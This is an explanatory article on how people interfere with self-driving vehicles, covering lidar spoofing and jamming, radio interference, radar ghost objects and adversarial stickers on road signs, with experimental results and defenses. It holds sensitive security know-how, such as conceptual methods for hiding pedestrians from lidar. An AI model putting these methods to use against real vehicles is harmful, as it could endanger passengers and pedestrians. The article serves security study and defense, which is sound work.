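# How people can attack or interfere with self-driving vehicles, and how this compares with technical failure

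## How does a self-driving vehicle work, and where can people interfere with it?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated system does all the driving within set conditions, with no person required to watch the road. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers through cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Google started a self-driving project in 2009 that later became Waymo, which opened rides without a safety driver to the public in 2020. People can interfere with these vehicles on purpose, for instance by standing in front of them, altering a road sign, sending false signals to a sensor or breaking into a computer. How much harm this interference does depends on how the vehicle uses sensor measurements to steer, brake and accelerate.

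Self-driving fleets are small compared with ordinary traffic, but they are growing quickly. Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026 that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire US fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

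### Driver assistance is something else

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 in a standard called J3016. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. These two levels are driver assistance, and a human driver stays responsible and has to keep watching. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. Robotaxis are Level 4, which needs no human driver as long as the vehicle stays within its set conditions, such as a certain city or certain weather. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself without those limits.

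Published research often doesn't distinguish driver assistance from self-driving. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, refers to a fatal Florida crash of a "Tesla autonomous vehicle", but the car was running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The survey also reviews an attack that used a pattern resembling dirt on the road to make a car steer left. That attack targeted automated lane centering, which is also Level 2.

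Such a result is hard to apply to a robotaxi, which has different safeguards from a car with driver assistance. A robotaxi usually has lidar and a detailed map that its software can check the painted lines against, while many cars with driver assistance depend mainly on cameras. But a car with driver assistance has a driver who can grab the wheel.

### From a child in the road to the brakes

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle with no safety operator aboard struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street toward the school from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that the crash happened during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked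 vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026).

Most self-driving vehicles would process a scene like this one through roughly the same chain of stages. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, describes this chain as a modular architecture, in which separate pieces of software each do one job and pass on the result.

Sensing comes first, and each sensor contributes something different:

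- Cameras record color and texture, so they are the sensors for traffic lights, signs and telling a child from a trash can.
- Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and so builds a three-dimensional cloud of points.
- Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed, and it copes better than cameras or lidar with rain and fog.
- A satellite receiver works out where on Earth the vehicle is from the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), of which GPS is one.
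- An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, which lets the software carry a position estimate forward for a while when satellite signals drop out.

Some vehicles add ultrasonic sensors to detect objects close to the bodywork. While the SUV hides the child, the sensors may be unable to detect the child.

The perception software takes in the images, point clouds and radar measurements. It first cleans and synchronizes them, so that a camera frame and a lidar scan describe the same instant. It then produces a list of objects, each with a type, a size and a position. The entry for the child might be "pedestrian, 15 meters ahead, 3 meters to the right of our path." Perception often includes sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' data into one estimate. For example, the camera supplies the label "pedestrian" and the lidar supplies the distance. Some designs merge the data before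 looking for objects, while others let each sensor's software find its own objects and compare the lists afterward.

Localization runs alongside perception and determines where the vehicle is. It uses satellite and inertial data, and compares camera or lidar data with a stored high-definition map. It then passes on a position and heading precise enough to identify the vehicle's lane. Zhang and colleagues point out that self-driving cars rely so heavily on fusion because they need this precision. In the example of the child, localization determines whether the spot 3 meters to the right is on the sidewalk or the roadway.

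Tracking links the object lists from successive frames, so that a pedestrian who appears in several frames is treated as one person with a speed and a direction. It can also discard an object that appears in only one frame. Prediction uses these tracks and the map to estimate the paths each person or vehicle is likely to follow over the next few seconds. Planning uses the predicted paths, the vehicle's own position and the route to the destination to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for every point along it. Control turns the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

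Suppose, using invented but ordinary numbers, that the vehicle is moving at 10 meters per second (about 22 mph) when the child appears at the position above, running at 3 meters per second. The child reaches the vehicle's path after 1 second and needs another two-thirds of a second to cross it, if the vehicle is 2 meters wide. At constant speed the vehicle arrives after 1.5 seconds, while the child is still crossing, so the two would collide. Braking to a stop at 7 meters per second squared takes v²/2a = 100/14, or about 7.1 meters. That leaves 7.9 meters, which the vehicle covers in 0.79 seconds, so every stage from sensing to control must finish within that time. If a parked SUV, a software fault or a deliberate attack delays detection by a full second, the vehicle can't stop before reaching the child's path. An attacker who instead wants the vehicle to brake for a false object needs the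 false measurement to get through all the later stages without being rejected.

### Stopping when in doubt

A self-driving vehicle sometimes cannot continue safely because a sensor fails, localization can no longer match the street to the map, or the planner finds no acceptable path. It then tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. A Level 4 system has to do this without help from anyone inside. Pulling over to the curb is better than stopping in the lane, and a car that stops on a freeway or across tram tracks creates a new hazard.

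To cause a particular collision, an attacker has to get a specific error through every stage of the driving system at the right moment, but to make the vehicle stop, it may be enough to block its path or make the software less certain that the path is clear. Designers can make the vehicle less likely to stop in these cases, but it will then also be less likely to stop for a real child.

### End-to-end models

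Some developers have moved from the modular design to an end-to-end driving model. This is one large neural network, or several trained together, that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or driving commands. Engineers don't specify in advance what information passes between the stages. There may be no object list to check for the missing child, so it is harder to work out where an error, accidental or planted, came in. But the model can learn behavior that would be very hard to write down as rules.

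Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving from their survey as an "unusual" architecture, so their account of how attacks spread through a vehicle applies only to modular designs. This omission matters because Tesla and the British company Wayve already build their driving software around end-to-end models. Learned behavior is also spreading more widely. Pony AI first trains its driving software in basic skills, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the software practices in simulated traffic and developers adjust it according to the results.

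### The parts outside the vehicle

A robotaxi also depends on systems that its operator runs from elsewhere.

Maps are one place where people can interfere with a self-driving vehicle. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis over a software flaw that could send them onto flooded roads. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, the company updated its maps and set tighter limits on the weather in which the vehicles may drive, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

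Update servers send new software to vehicles through a wireless network, a process called an over-the-air update. An earlier Waymo recall dealt with vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected vehicle already had the new software and that Waymo owned them all, so nobody had to ask thousands of car owners to visit a dealer.

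Remote assistance staff answer queries from a vehicle, such as whether cones ahead close the lane, or suggest a path, usually without steering it directly. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that a bigger fleet will need more of these staff and calls them "teleoperators," a word that suggests more direct control than they normally have. Finally, the ride-booking system takes orders through a phone app and sends each vehicle instructions on whom to collect and where to go.

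All four let an operator change the behavior of the whole fleet at once. Rivers reports that in November 2026 Waymo stopped offering freeway trips nationwide in response to a series of incursions into closed freeway lanes. An ordinary carmaker has no comparable control. But an intruder who gained access to the same systems, or an employee who misused them, could also affect thousands of vehicles, whereas someone with a laser at the roadside can affect only one or a few.

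### Safety, security and the attacker in mind

Security deals with harm that someone causes on purpose, while safety deals with accidental harm from a broken part, a software fault or a situation the designers did not foresee.

The freeway problem was a safety problem, since nothing suggests that anyone had set out to fool the vehicles. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none involving a collision or an injury. The same weakness would become a security problem if somebody deliberately disguised a closure. The second November recall, which concerned vehicles that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, shows how safety and security can conflict. A vehicle that stops more readily for a raised hand is also easier for someone posing as an officer to stop.

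To judge a security claim, one needs to know what kind of attacker it assumes. A threat model is a description of that attacker's goals, knowledge and access, the money, skill and time they have, and the risk of getting caught they will accept. The goal might be a crash, a traffic jam, a free ride, stolen data or a protest. Access can mean standing on the sidewalk, touching the vehicle, getting onto a network or working for a supplier. A defense that keeps a bored teenager from stopping a robotaxi may not work against a hostile government.

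Researchers sort attacks into three grades by how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of the target's internal workings, for example the structure of its object detector and all the numbers inside it. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of this, perhaps the make of the lidar but not the software behind it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can only watch how the system responds. In the strictest version, which Gupta and Passerone call the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the model's final answer, without any indication of its confidence.

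A successful white-box attack on a publicly available detector shows that a weakness exists. It is weaker evidence about a commercial robotaxi, because the operator keeps the software private. The evidence is stronger if the attack transfers, meaning that a pattern made to fool one model also fools another, as some patterns do.

### Four routes of interference

Human interference reaches a vehicle by four routes, which differ mainly in where they enter the chain.

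An attacker can send false signals by transmitting light, radio waves or sound at a sensor or receiver. This makes the vehicle's measurements of the street wrong without changing the street itself. Spoofing means sending a signal that the device accepts as real, and jamming means overwhelming the device with interference so that it can measure little or nothing.

People can alter the street scene while the vehicle's sensors still work properly. They can deface a sign, paint a false line or put up an adversarial pattern (a printed, projected or shaped pattern computed to make a machine-learning model misread what the camera records). The error first appears in perception, or in localization if the change affects a landmark on the map.

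People can interfere with the vehicle by force or obstruction, without any deception. They can stand in front of it, box it in, cover a sensor or break a window. The planner may then have no acceptable path, even if every stage of the software is working correctly.

An attacker who breaks into the computer systems can skip the early stages. They might get in through a wireless connection, a port inside the vehicle, the operator's servers, a staff account or a supplier's software. With enough access, they could change the map, the model or the commands sent to the steering and brakes. This kind of attack usually takes the most skill and is the most likely to affect many vehicles at once.

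Academic research covers these routes unevenly. Zhang and colleagues studied 121 papers in detail, all on sensor attacks and defenses against them, and excluded network attacks. Gupta and Passerone sort attacks on vehicle vision by whether they target the training data, the model or the model's input. Their eight types of attack range from poisoned training data to intercepted communications. Neither scheme includes standing in front of the car, which costs nothing and takes no knowledge of the software.

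## Can false signals make lidar and radar see objects that are absent, or miss ones that are present?

Lidar and radar send out energy and measure the echoes that come back. Each sensor has to pick out its own echoes from everything else that reaches its receiver, so someone who transmits a convincing fake echo can change what the vehicle measures without touching it. Researchers have done this to both types of sensor, mostly at short range and low speed, though one team has hidden a pedestrian from the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h (37 mph).

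### How a false pulse changes a distance

The delay between a lidar's pulse and its echo covers the trip to the object and back, so

distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

For an object 20 meters away, the pulse travels 40 meters out and back, which takes about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimeters to the measured distance. If a false pulse arrives 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 5 meters away.

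A lidar's receiver detects light, and a plain pulse has nothing to identify the laser that produced it. The electronics look for a peak in the incoming light and use its arrival time. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) explains that the real echo still reaches the sensor during an attack, but it is usually weaker than the attacker's light, which comes straight from a laser instead of scattering off an object. The lidar then uses the arrival time of the attacker's pulse instead of the echo's.

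In an injection attack, false pulses create points in the shape of an object that isn't there. In a removal attack, they displace or scramble the points on a real object so that the detection software misses it. A false object may only have to last a few scans to make a vehicle brake hard. Hiding a pedestrian is harder, because a typical lidar scans the scene about ten times a second and the software has to miss the pedestrian in nearly every scan until it is too late to stop. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, a removal attack leads to a collision only if it works almost without interruption, still works at close range and affects a lidar that dominates the result when sensor data is combined. They also list attacks that slow the detection software, which can lead to a collision too.

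An attacker has to synchronize with the lidar to put false points in exact places. This means detecting its laser light, working out where it is in its scanning pattern and predicting when it will fire next. An unsynchronized attack sends light without regard to the pattern. It requires far less knowledge of the lidar, but the attacker can't use it to create false points in a chosen shape.

### Lidars that are harder to predict

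The first lidar spoofing attack, in 2015, relayed a lidar's own pulses back to it. Because the attacker had to receive each pulse before returning it, the false object could never appear closer than the attacker's equipment. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes how later teams overcame this limit by synchronizing their pulses with the lidar. Those teams injected about 10 false points in 2017 and about 200 in 2020. With better optics and electronics, Sato's team injected more than 6,000, enough to form the recognizable shape of a person or car.

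Nearly all earlier work had used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. When the team tested nine models, they could inject a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. Two features of newer lidars help explain the difference.

The first is timing randomization, which varies when each pulse leaves the lidar. An attacker who mispredicts that time by 100 nanoseconds places a false point 15 meters from where they intended, so the points meant to form a fake pedestrian end up scattered. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, lists this feature for several models released since 2019 but for none of the older Velodyne models.

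Pulse fingerprinting lets a lidar check whether an echo is its own. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but the lidar appears to send two pulses per measurement, with a gap that keeps changing, and to reject echoes with the wrong gap. A more elaborate code would be harder to imitate, but it would need more pulses. That would require either more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or a shorter range.

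Manufacturers added timing randomization and fingerprinting to keep lidars on neighboring cars from interfering with one another. Both features still work fairly well against synchronized attacks, but less well against an attacker who only wants to hide something. Sato's team found that a rapid stream of unsynchronized pulses creates a false peak in almost every measurement, no matter when the lidar fires. The points in that direction turn into noise, and the affected area can be large enough to hide five cars. Timing randomization does not stop this attack. Fingerprinting blocked it almost completely until the same researchers found a way around that defense.

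### A pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h

In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented the most realistic lidar attack in this literature in a follow-up paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The earlier physical attacks it lists were made from at most 15 meters away, on targets that stood still or moved at no more than 5 km/h. Aiming from farther away had been a large part of the difficulty, because at 100 meters an error of one degree moves the beam by 1.7 meters. The team used an infrared camera to find the lidar by the infrared light it has to emit, and could follow a car from 110 meters away.

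The researchers placed their equipment 2 meters from the lane on a private road. A pedestrian stood 10 meters in front of it, also 2 meters from the lane, and a person drove toward them in a car with a lidar on the roof. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. They scored each lidar scan separately, counting it as a success if the detection software failed to find the pedestrian.

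For attacks at 60 km/h, the table shows the share of scans in which the software missed the pedestrian, alongside the share it missed with no attack. The Livox Horizon is a recent lidar without fingerprinting, while the Hesai AT128 has fingerprinting.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
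| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 meters away. A car traveling at 60 km/h needs roughly that distance to brake, not counting reaction time. If its software takes half a second to respond, the car would travel another 8 meters before braking, so the attack could end at 28 meters and still make a collision hard to avoid.

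The attack began when the car was about 100 meters from the pedestrian and 110 meters from the equipment. At 60 km/h, the car takes 4.8 seconds to cover the 80 meters to the braking distance, which is 48 scans at ten per second. The researchers measured only the last 50 meters, after the car had reached full speed, which took 3 seconds, or about 30 scans. The 96% figure is based on very little data. At that scan rate, four runs through the last 10 meters produce about 24 scans, so the software would have detected the pedestrian in just one of them. A single detection may not help much, since the tracking software may discard it.

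The team needed a faster stream of pulses for the fingerprinted AT128, because false pulses that are closer together are more likely to include two with the gap the lidar expects. A laser that fires this fast overheats and weakens, so the researchers fired only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted lidars, the new method removed at least 96% of the points in the target area, while the older method removed at most 20%.

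The driving results are weaker. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 meters. Between 20 and 30 meters, the software missed the pedestrian in half of the scans with or without the attack, so the 50% in the table doesn't show that the attack had any effect there. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and then didn't fire. They expect they could fix this. For now, fingerprinting seems to make the attack on a moving car considerably harder, but not impossible.

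### The test with software in control

The same researchers also attacked a small self-driving development vehicle. It ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and used a 2017 Velodyne lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. The vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable mock SUV when there was no interference, but drove into it under the removal attack. When the team injected a ghost wall, the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

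The vehicle went no faster than 5 km/h in the removal test, to avoid damage, and no faster than 15 km/h in the injection test. Its detection software grouped neighboring lidar points into objects and did not use camera or radar data, which might have contradicted the lidar. A human drove in the fast runs. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible, and their results make this plausible, but none of their runs combined high speed, a recent lidar and software in control.

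The setting also made the attack easier for Sato and colleagues. The road was flat, straight and otherwise empty, and they knew the lidar's height in advance, so their equipment only had to turn from side to side. A hilly street would require vertical aiming, which they don't expect to be difficult. The system cost a little over $12,000, including laboratory instruments, which is a modest obstacle, but building it took a lot of engineering. They told five lidar suppliers and eight self-driving companies about the attack, and they acknowledge that operators such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures.

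One countermeasure is to detect the attack and slow the vehicle down. Software should be able to recognize the removal attack because it fills part of the scan with random points. Slowing down would prevent many collisions, but it would not help against an attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle.

### Recovering a jammed scan

A better defense would let the vehicle keep driving. Until recently, researchers widely assumed that nobody could recover a jammed scan, because the false points look just like real ones. In 2026, Yoshida and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the attack, found useful information in the signal before the lidar computes these points. During each measurement, the lidar records how the incoming light rises and falls over time, but it normally keeps only the peak and discards the rest.

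Many recent lidars take several measurements at the same instant, each with its own laser and receiver. By the time an attacker's beam arrives, it is wider than the whole sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same moments. The real echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. The researchers trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to mark the false pulses so that the lidar can ignore them and use the highest remaining peak. Subtracting whatever the receivers had in common didn't work, because it left some attack pulses in place and produced many false points.

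The network was trained on simulated attacks and tested on a nearly production-ready lidar. Its reconstruction rate for vehicles hidden by jamming was 92% in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests. That is much better than losing them altogether, but 73% is too low for a planner that has to brake for the car ahead. The method also requires a lidar that outputs data it would otherwise discard, so operators can't add the method to every existing sensor through a software update.

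*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that ordinary flat mirrors can add objects to a lidar scan or remove them without any foreign pulse, by redirecting the lidar's laser beams. It reports that this disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving behavior. Fingerprinting should not help, because the returning light is the lidar's own. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *D-SLAMSpoof* that false pulses can also mislead a vehicle about its position.

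### Radio interference with a lidar

An attacker can also interfere with the lidar's electronics rather than its light. Wires and circuit tracks act as unintended antennas, so a strong radio signal nearby can create false voltages in them. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on five commercial lidars and produced four effects.

The mildest effect was a distance error of around 10 centimeters, which made little difference to five object detectors; they kept more than 92% of their normal accuracy. The researchers could also make points disappear, create false ones and switch a lidar off.

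Points disappeared for two reasons. At some frequencies, the interference swamped the receiver, which could then no longer register the real echo. At others, it disturbed the sensors that monitor the lidar's own condition. One lidar at about 40°C reported temperatures that jumped between −200°C and 150°C, and it apparently treated this as a fault and discarded its measurements. The researchers distinguished the two causes by slowly weakening the interference. The points came back gradually if the receiver had been swamped, but all at once if the lidar had detected a fault.

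The interference shut the lidar down in a similar way. It disturbed the part that measures how fast the lidar's motor turns, and the lidar switched itself off. It stayed off after the signal stopped, until someone restarted it. The lidar monitors motor speed because a laser that stops moving could injure someone's eyes, but this safety feature gave the attacker a way to disable the sensor.

All five lidars lost points. The three that had both randomized timing and coded pulses lost only part of the scan, while the other two lost all of it. Only two of the five shut down, both older models. The researchers reported results for false points on two lidars. They injected more than 16,000 into a VLP-16 and could also arrange points in the shape of a pedestrian.

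This attack's weakness is its short range. Jin and colleagues could hide a car from up to 5.5 meters away, but could shut down a lidar only from 30 to 50 centimeters. The antenna is much easier to aim than a laser because it still worked when pointed 35 degrees to the side. In tests with a VLP-16 lidar moving at less than 10 km/h, the attack hid the attacker's car in 87% of scans when it drove close to the target vehicle, and in 84% when it stood at the roadside. The team did not test the attack on a commercial self-driving vehicle, which might have better shielding and would have other sensors. Shielding and filters are the obvious remedies, though they add cost and complexity. The lidars had already gone through the industry's normal interference testing, which suggests that those tests don't cover deliberate attacks very well.

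### How radar measures distance and speed

Most car radars transmit a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, called a sweep or chirp. When the echo of a sweep returns, the transmitter has already moved on to a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × frequency difference / (2 × sweep rate).

Suppose the transmitted frequency rises by 50 megahertz every microsecond. An echo from 20 meters away arrives after 0.133 microseconds, so its frequency is about 6.7 megahertz lower than the one being transmitted at that moment. At 40 meters, the difference would be twice as large.

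To get the speed, the radar compares successive sweeps. Between one sweep and the next, a moving object gets slightly closer or farther away, which shifts the phase of the echo, meaning its position within the wave cycle:

phase shift = 4π × speed × time between sweeps / wavelength.

At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is just under 4 millimeters. An object approaching at 10 meters per second covers only 0.2 millimeters in 20 microseconds, but this shifts the phase by about 37 degrees. That shift is easy to measure over a series of sweeps, and a radar commonly sends 256 sweeps per frame.

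To create a ghost object, an attacker transmits sweeps like the radar's own, with a delay that matches the false distance and a phase shift that matches the false speed. The distance and speed must be consistent, because tracking software could flag an object that gets 10 meters closer every second while its measured speed is zero. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) showed that a single rogue radar could fake both consistently.

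An attacker can hide a real object by exploiting how radar detects objects. The usual detector compares the signal at each combination of distance and speed with the average of its neighbors, and reports only what stands out. If an attacker adds clutter around a real car's echo, the average rises and the car no longer stands out. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) demonstrated the use of noise to hide physical objects from real automotive radars, over the air and in the frequency range that cars use. It also describes several moving ghosts at chosen angles.

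### Attacking an unfamiliar radar

All this requires knowing the radar's sweep pattern, which most early attackers assumed they knew. In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) built a system that listens to an unfamiliar radar for a few frames, estimates its sweep pattern and then attacks. Precise timing matters as much as with lidar, because an error of 20 nanoseconds in predicting the next frame moves the ghost by 3 meters.

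In simulations of typical car radars, more than 90% of the attack frames succeeded, and most of those placed the false object within about 1.3 meters of the intended distance. Hiding a real car worked much less well when it was closer than about 25 meters, because its echo was stronger than the signal from an attacker 75 meters away. A vehicle traveling at 60 km/h would have just enough room to stop in 25 meters if it reacted almost immediately.

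Hunt and colleagues also ran the attack with real equipment. In one test, the attacker and the radar stood 15 meters apart while a car drove away at 9 meters per second. The attack began when the car was at 50 meters, and the car vanished from the radar's detections. In another test, the researchers hid the departing car and added a false one, so the radar reported a car approaching. They repeated this with the attacker and the radar in separate moving vehicles.

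These physical tests ran at 1.5 gigahertz, far below the 76 to 81 gigahertz of car radars, because suitable equipment for the higher band costs tens of thousands of dollars. As a result, the radar could only distinguish objects at least about 6 meters apart, and most ghosts landed within 10 meters of the target distance. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can learn a radar's pattern in real time, but the 2022 work is better evidence that real car radars are vulnerable. Neither study tested a complete self-driving vehicle.

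### Randomized sweeps

As with lidar, the natural defense is to make the signal less predictable, here through small random changes to the timing or steepness of the radar's sweeps. If an attacker mispredicts the timing by just one microsecond, the ghost appears 150 meters from its intended place. According to Hunt and colleagues, no commercially available radar of this type made such changes in 2023.

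The researchers tried the idea on their own test radar by randomizing when each frame started, which made the precise ghosts unreliable. They then had their attack system detect the randomization and respond by spreading clutter across about 1,000 meters of distance and a wide range of speeds, which still made the target car disappear. Much as with lidar, randomization stops an attacker from placing false objects precisely, but someone who can transmit enough interference can still hide real ones. Such widespread interference is probably easier to notice than the original attack, which raised the overall noise level only slightly.

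An attacker who uses a reflector doesn't have to predict when the radar's sweep starts, because the reflector returns whatever sweep the radar sends. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes mmSpoof, a system that altered and reflected the signals of commercial car radars and had a range of more than 100 meters.

Attackers can also use passive tags, made of materials whose fine structure changes how they reflect radio waves. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) reports that one such design, MetaWave, manipulated distance measurements with 97% accuracy and speed measurements with 91% across 20 environments. Hunt and colleagues point out that an attacker has to design each tag for a particular radar and location, and can't move the false object once the tag is in place.

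## Can altered signs, road markings and written words mislead the cameras?

Unlike a false laser pulse, which corrupts the sensor's measurement, a sticker on a stop sign can make the software misinterpret an accurate one. Researchers have caused such errors with stickers, posters, imitation road repairs, beams of light and written instructions. Most of their tests used either software running outside a vehicle or cars with driver assistance. In the largest test on commercial cars, nearly all attempts to hide a sign from the software failed, but faking a sign has proved much easier.

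### A pattern for every viewpoint

A classifier is a model that picks one label for a whole image. It uses the color values of the pixels to calculate a score for each label, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", and picks the label with the highest score. Someone who knows the model's internal numbers can calculate how changing each pixel would affect each score, and then change many pixels slightly so that a wrong label scores highest. In a digital image, this adversarial pattern can be too faint for a person to notice.

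Faint patterns added to a sign rarely fool cameras outdoors. A stop sign looks six times as wide from 5 meters as from 30, so detail that a camera records up close disappears at a distance. The pattern also looks narrower from the side, sun and shade change its colors, and a printer can't reproduce every color exactly. The attacker can alter only the sign, while many digital attacks alter the background too.

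In 2017, two groups got around this by computing a single pattern against many views at once. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a general method, called Expectation Over Transformation, and used it to make solid objects that classifiers mislabeled from many angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took a similar approach to road signs, using photographs from different distances and angles as well as artificial changes in brightness and position. In simplified form, their program searched for the pattern with the lowest value of

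average error over all views + size of the pattern + printing error,

where "error" means how far the classifier is from giving the label the attacker wants. The average favors a pattern that works fairly well from everywhere over one that works perfectly from a single spot. Such a pattern has to be visible, so the team confined it to shapes that resemble graffiti.

### The stickers on the stop sign

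The resulting experiment is probably the best-known attack on the vision of self-driving cars, although it didn't involve a self-driving car. Eykholt's team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 meters) away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video filmed while driving toward the sign.

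The researchers had built the classifier themselves and knew everything about it, and it could tell apart only 17 types of sign. They filmed with a smartphone on a car that went no faster than 20 mph, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the classifier gave the label they wanted about 70% of the time.

The cropping set off a dispute, because a car has to find a sign before it can read it. It does this with a detector, which searches the whole image, draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu's team suspected that the pattern failed because a detector's boxes are imprecise, so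 the pattern lands in a slightly different part of the box each time. They had already failed to fool a detector with printed signs of their own, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017).

They cautioned that detectors might not be immune. A year later, several of the sticker researchers designed new posters and stickers to fool a detector, YOLO v2. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that the detector then missed a stop sign from up to 30 feet (9 meters) away. It remained unclear whether this would work on a moving vehicle.

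### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested these attacks on cars that people can buy, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. Each car had driver assistance that shows recognized signs on a display. They set up stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove past them at 5 mph, the speed limit there.

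The team tested three published ways of hiding a sign: RP2 (the 2018 version of the sticker method) and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They computed each pattern against two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars' unknown software. Because not every car recognized both types of sign, they tested 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, with three runs each.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign every time despite the attack. The attack succeeded in all three runs of the other two combinations, both of which involved the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to unfamiliar models.

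The published success rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. FTE had the best reported rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2, the sticker attack, had the worst, 18.9%, yet it reliably hid the stop sign from one car. The sticker attack's reputation therefore has some basis, but putting those stickers on a random stop sign would probably have no effect on most of these cars.

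### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Part of the gap may come from what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, in which some cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its position, however long that takes. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there.

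This makes sense because a truck may block the car's view of a sign that still applies. It also means that an attacker has to succeed only once to fake a sign, but has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect a real sign in order to hide it.

Suppose the software gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign as the car approaches. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it all 20 times. A fake sign that the software mistakes for a real one only 10% of the time is far more likely to succeed, with about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being mistaken for real at least once.

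The paper's own metrics are more detailed. They divide the approach into n distance ranges and use the measured success rate in each range, f₁ to fₙ:

chance of hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)ᵏ

chance of faking = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]ᵏ

Here k is the number of chances to memorize the sign within each range. It depends on the car's speed and on how long the software must detect a sign before memorizing it.

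When Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to the three hiding methods, two of the methods nearly stopped working. The table shows results for attacks by someone who knows exactly how the detector works.

| Hiding method | Frames in which the detector missed the stop sign | Approaches in which it would miss the sign throughout (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
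| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

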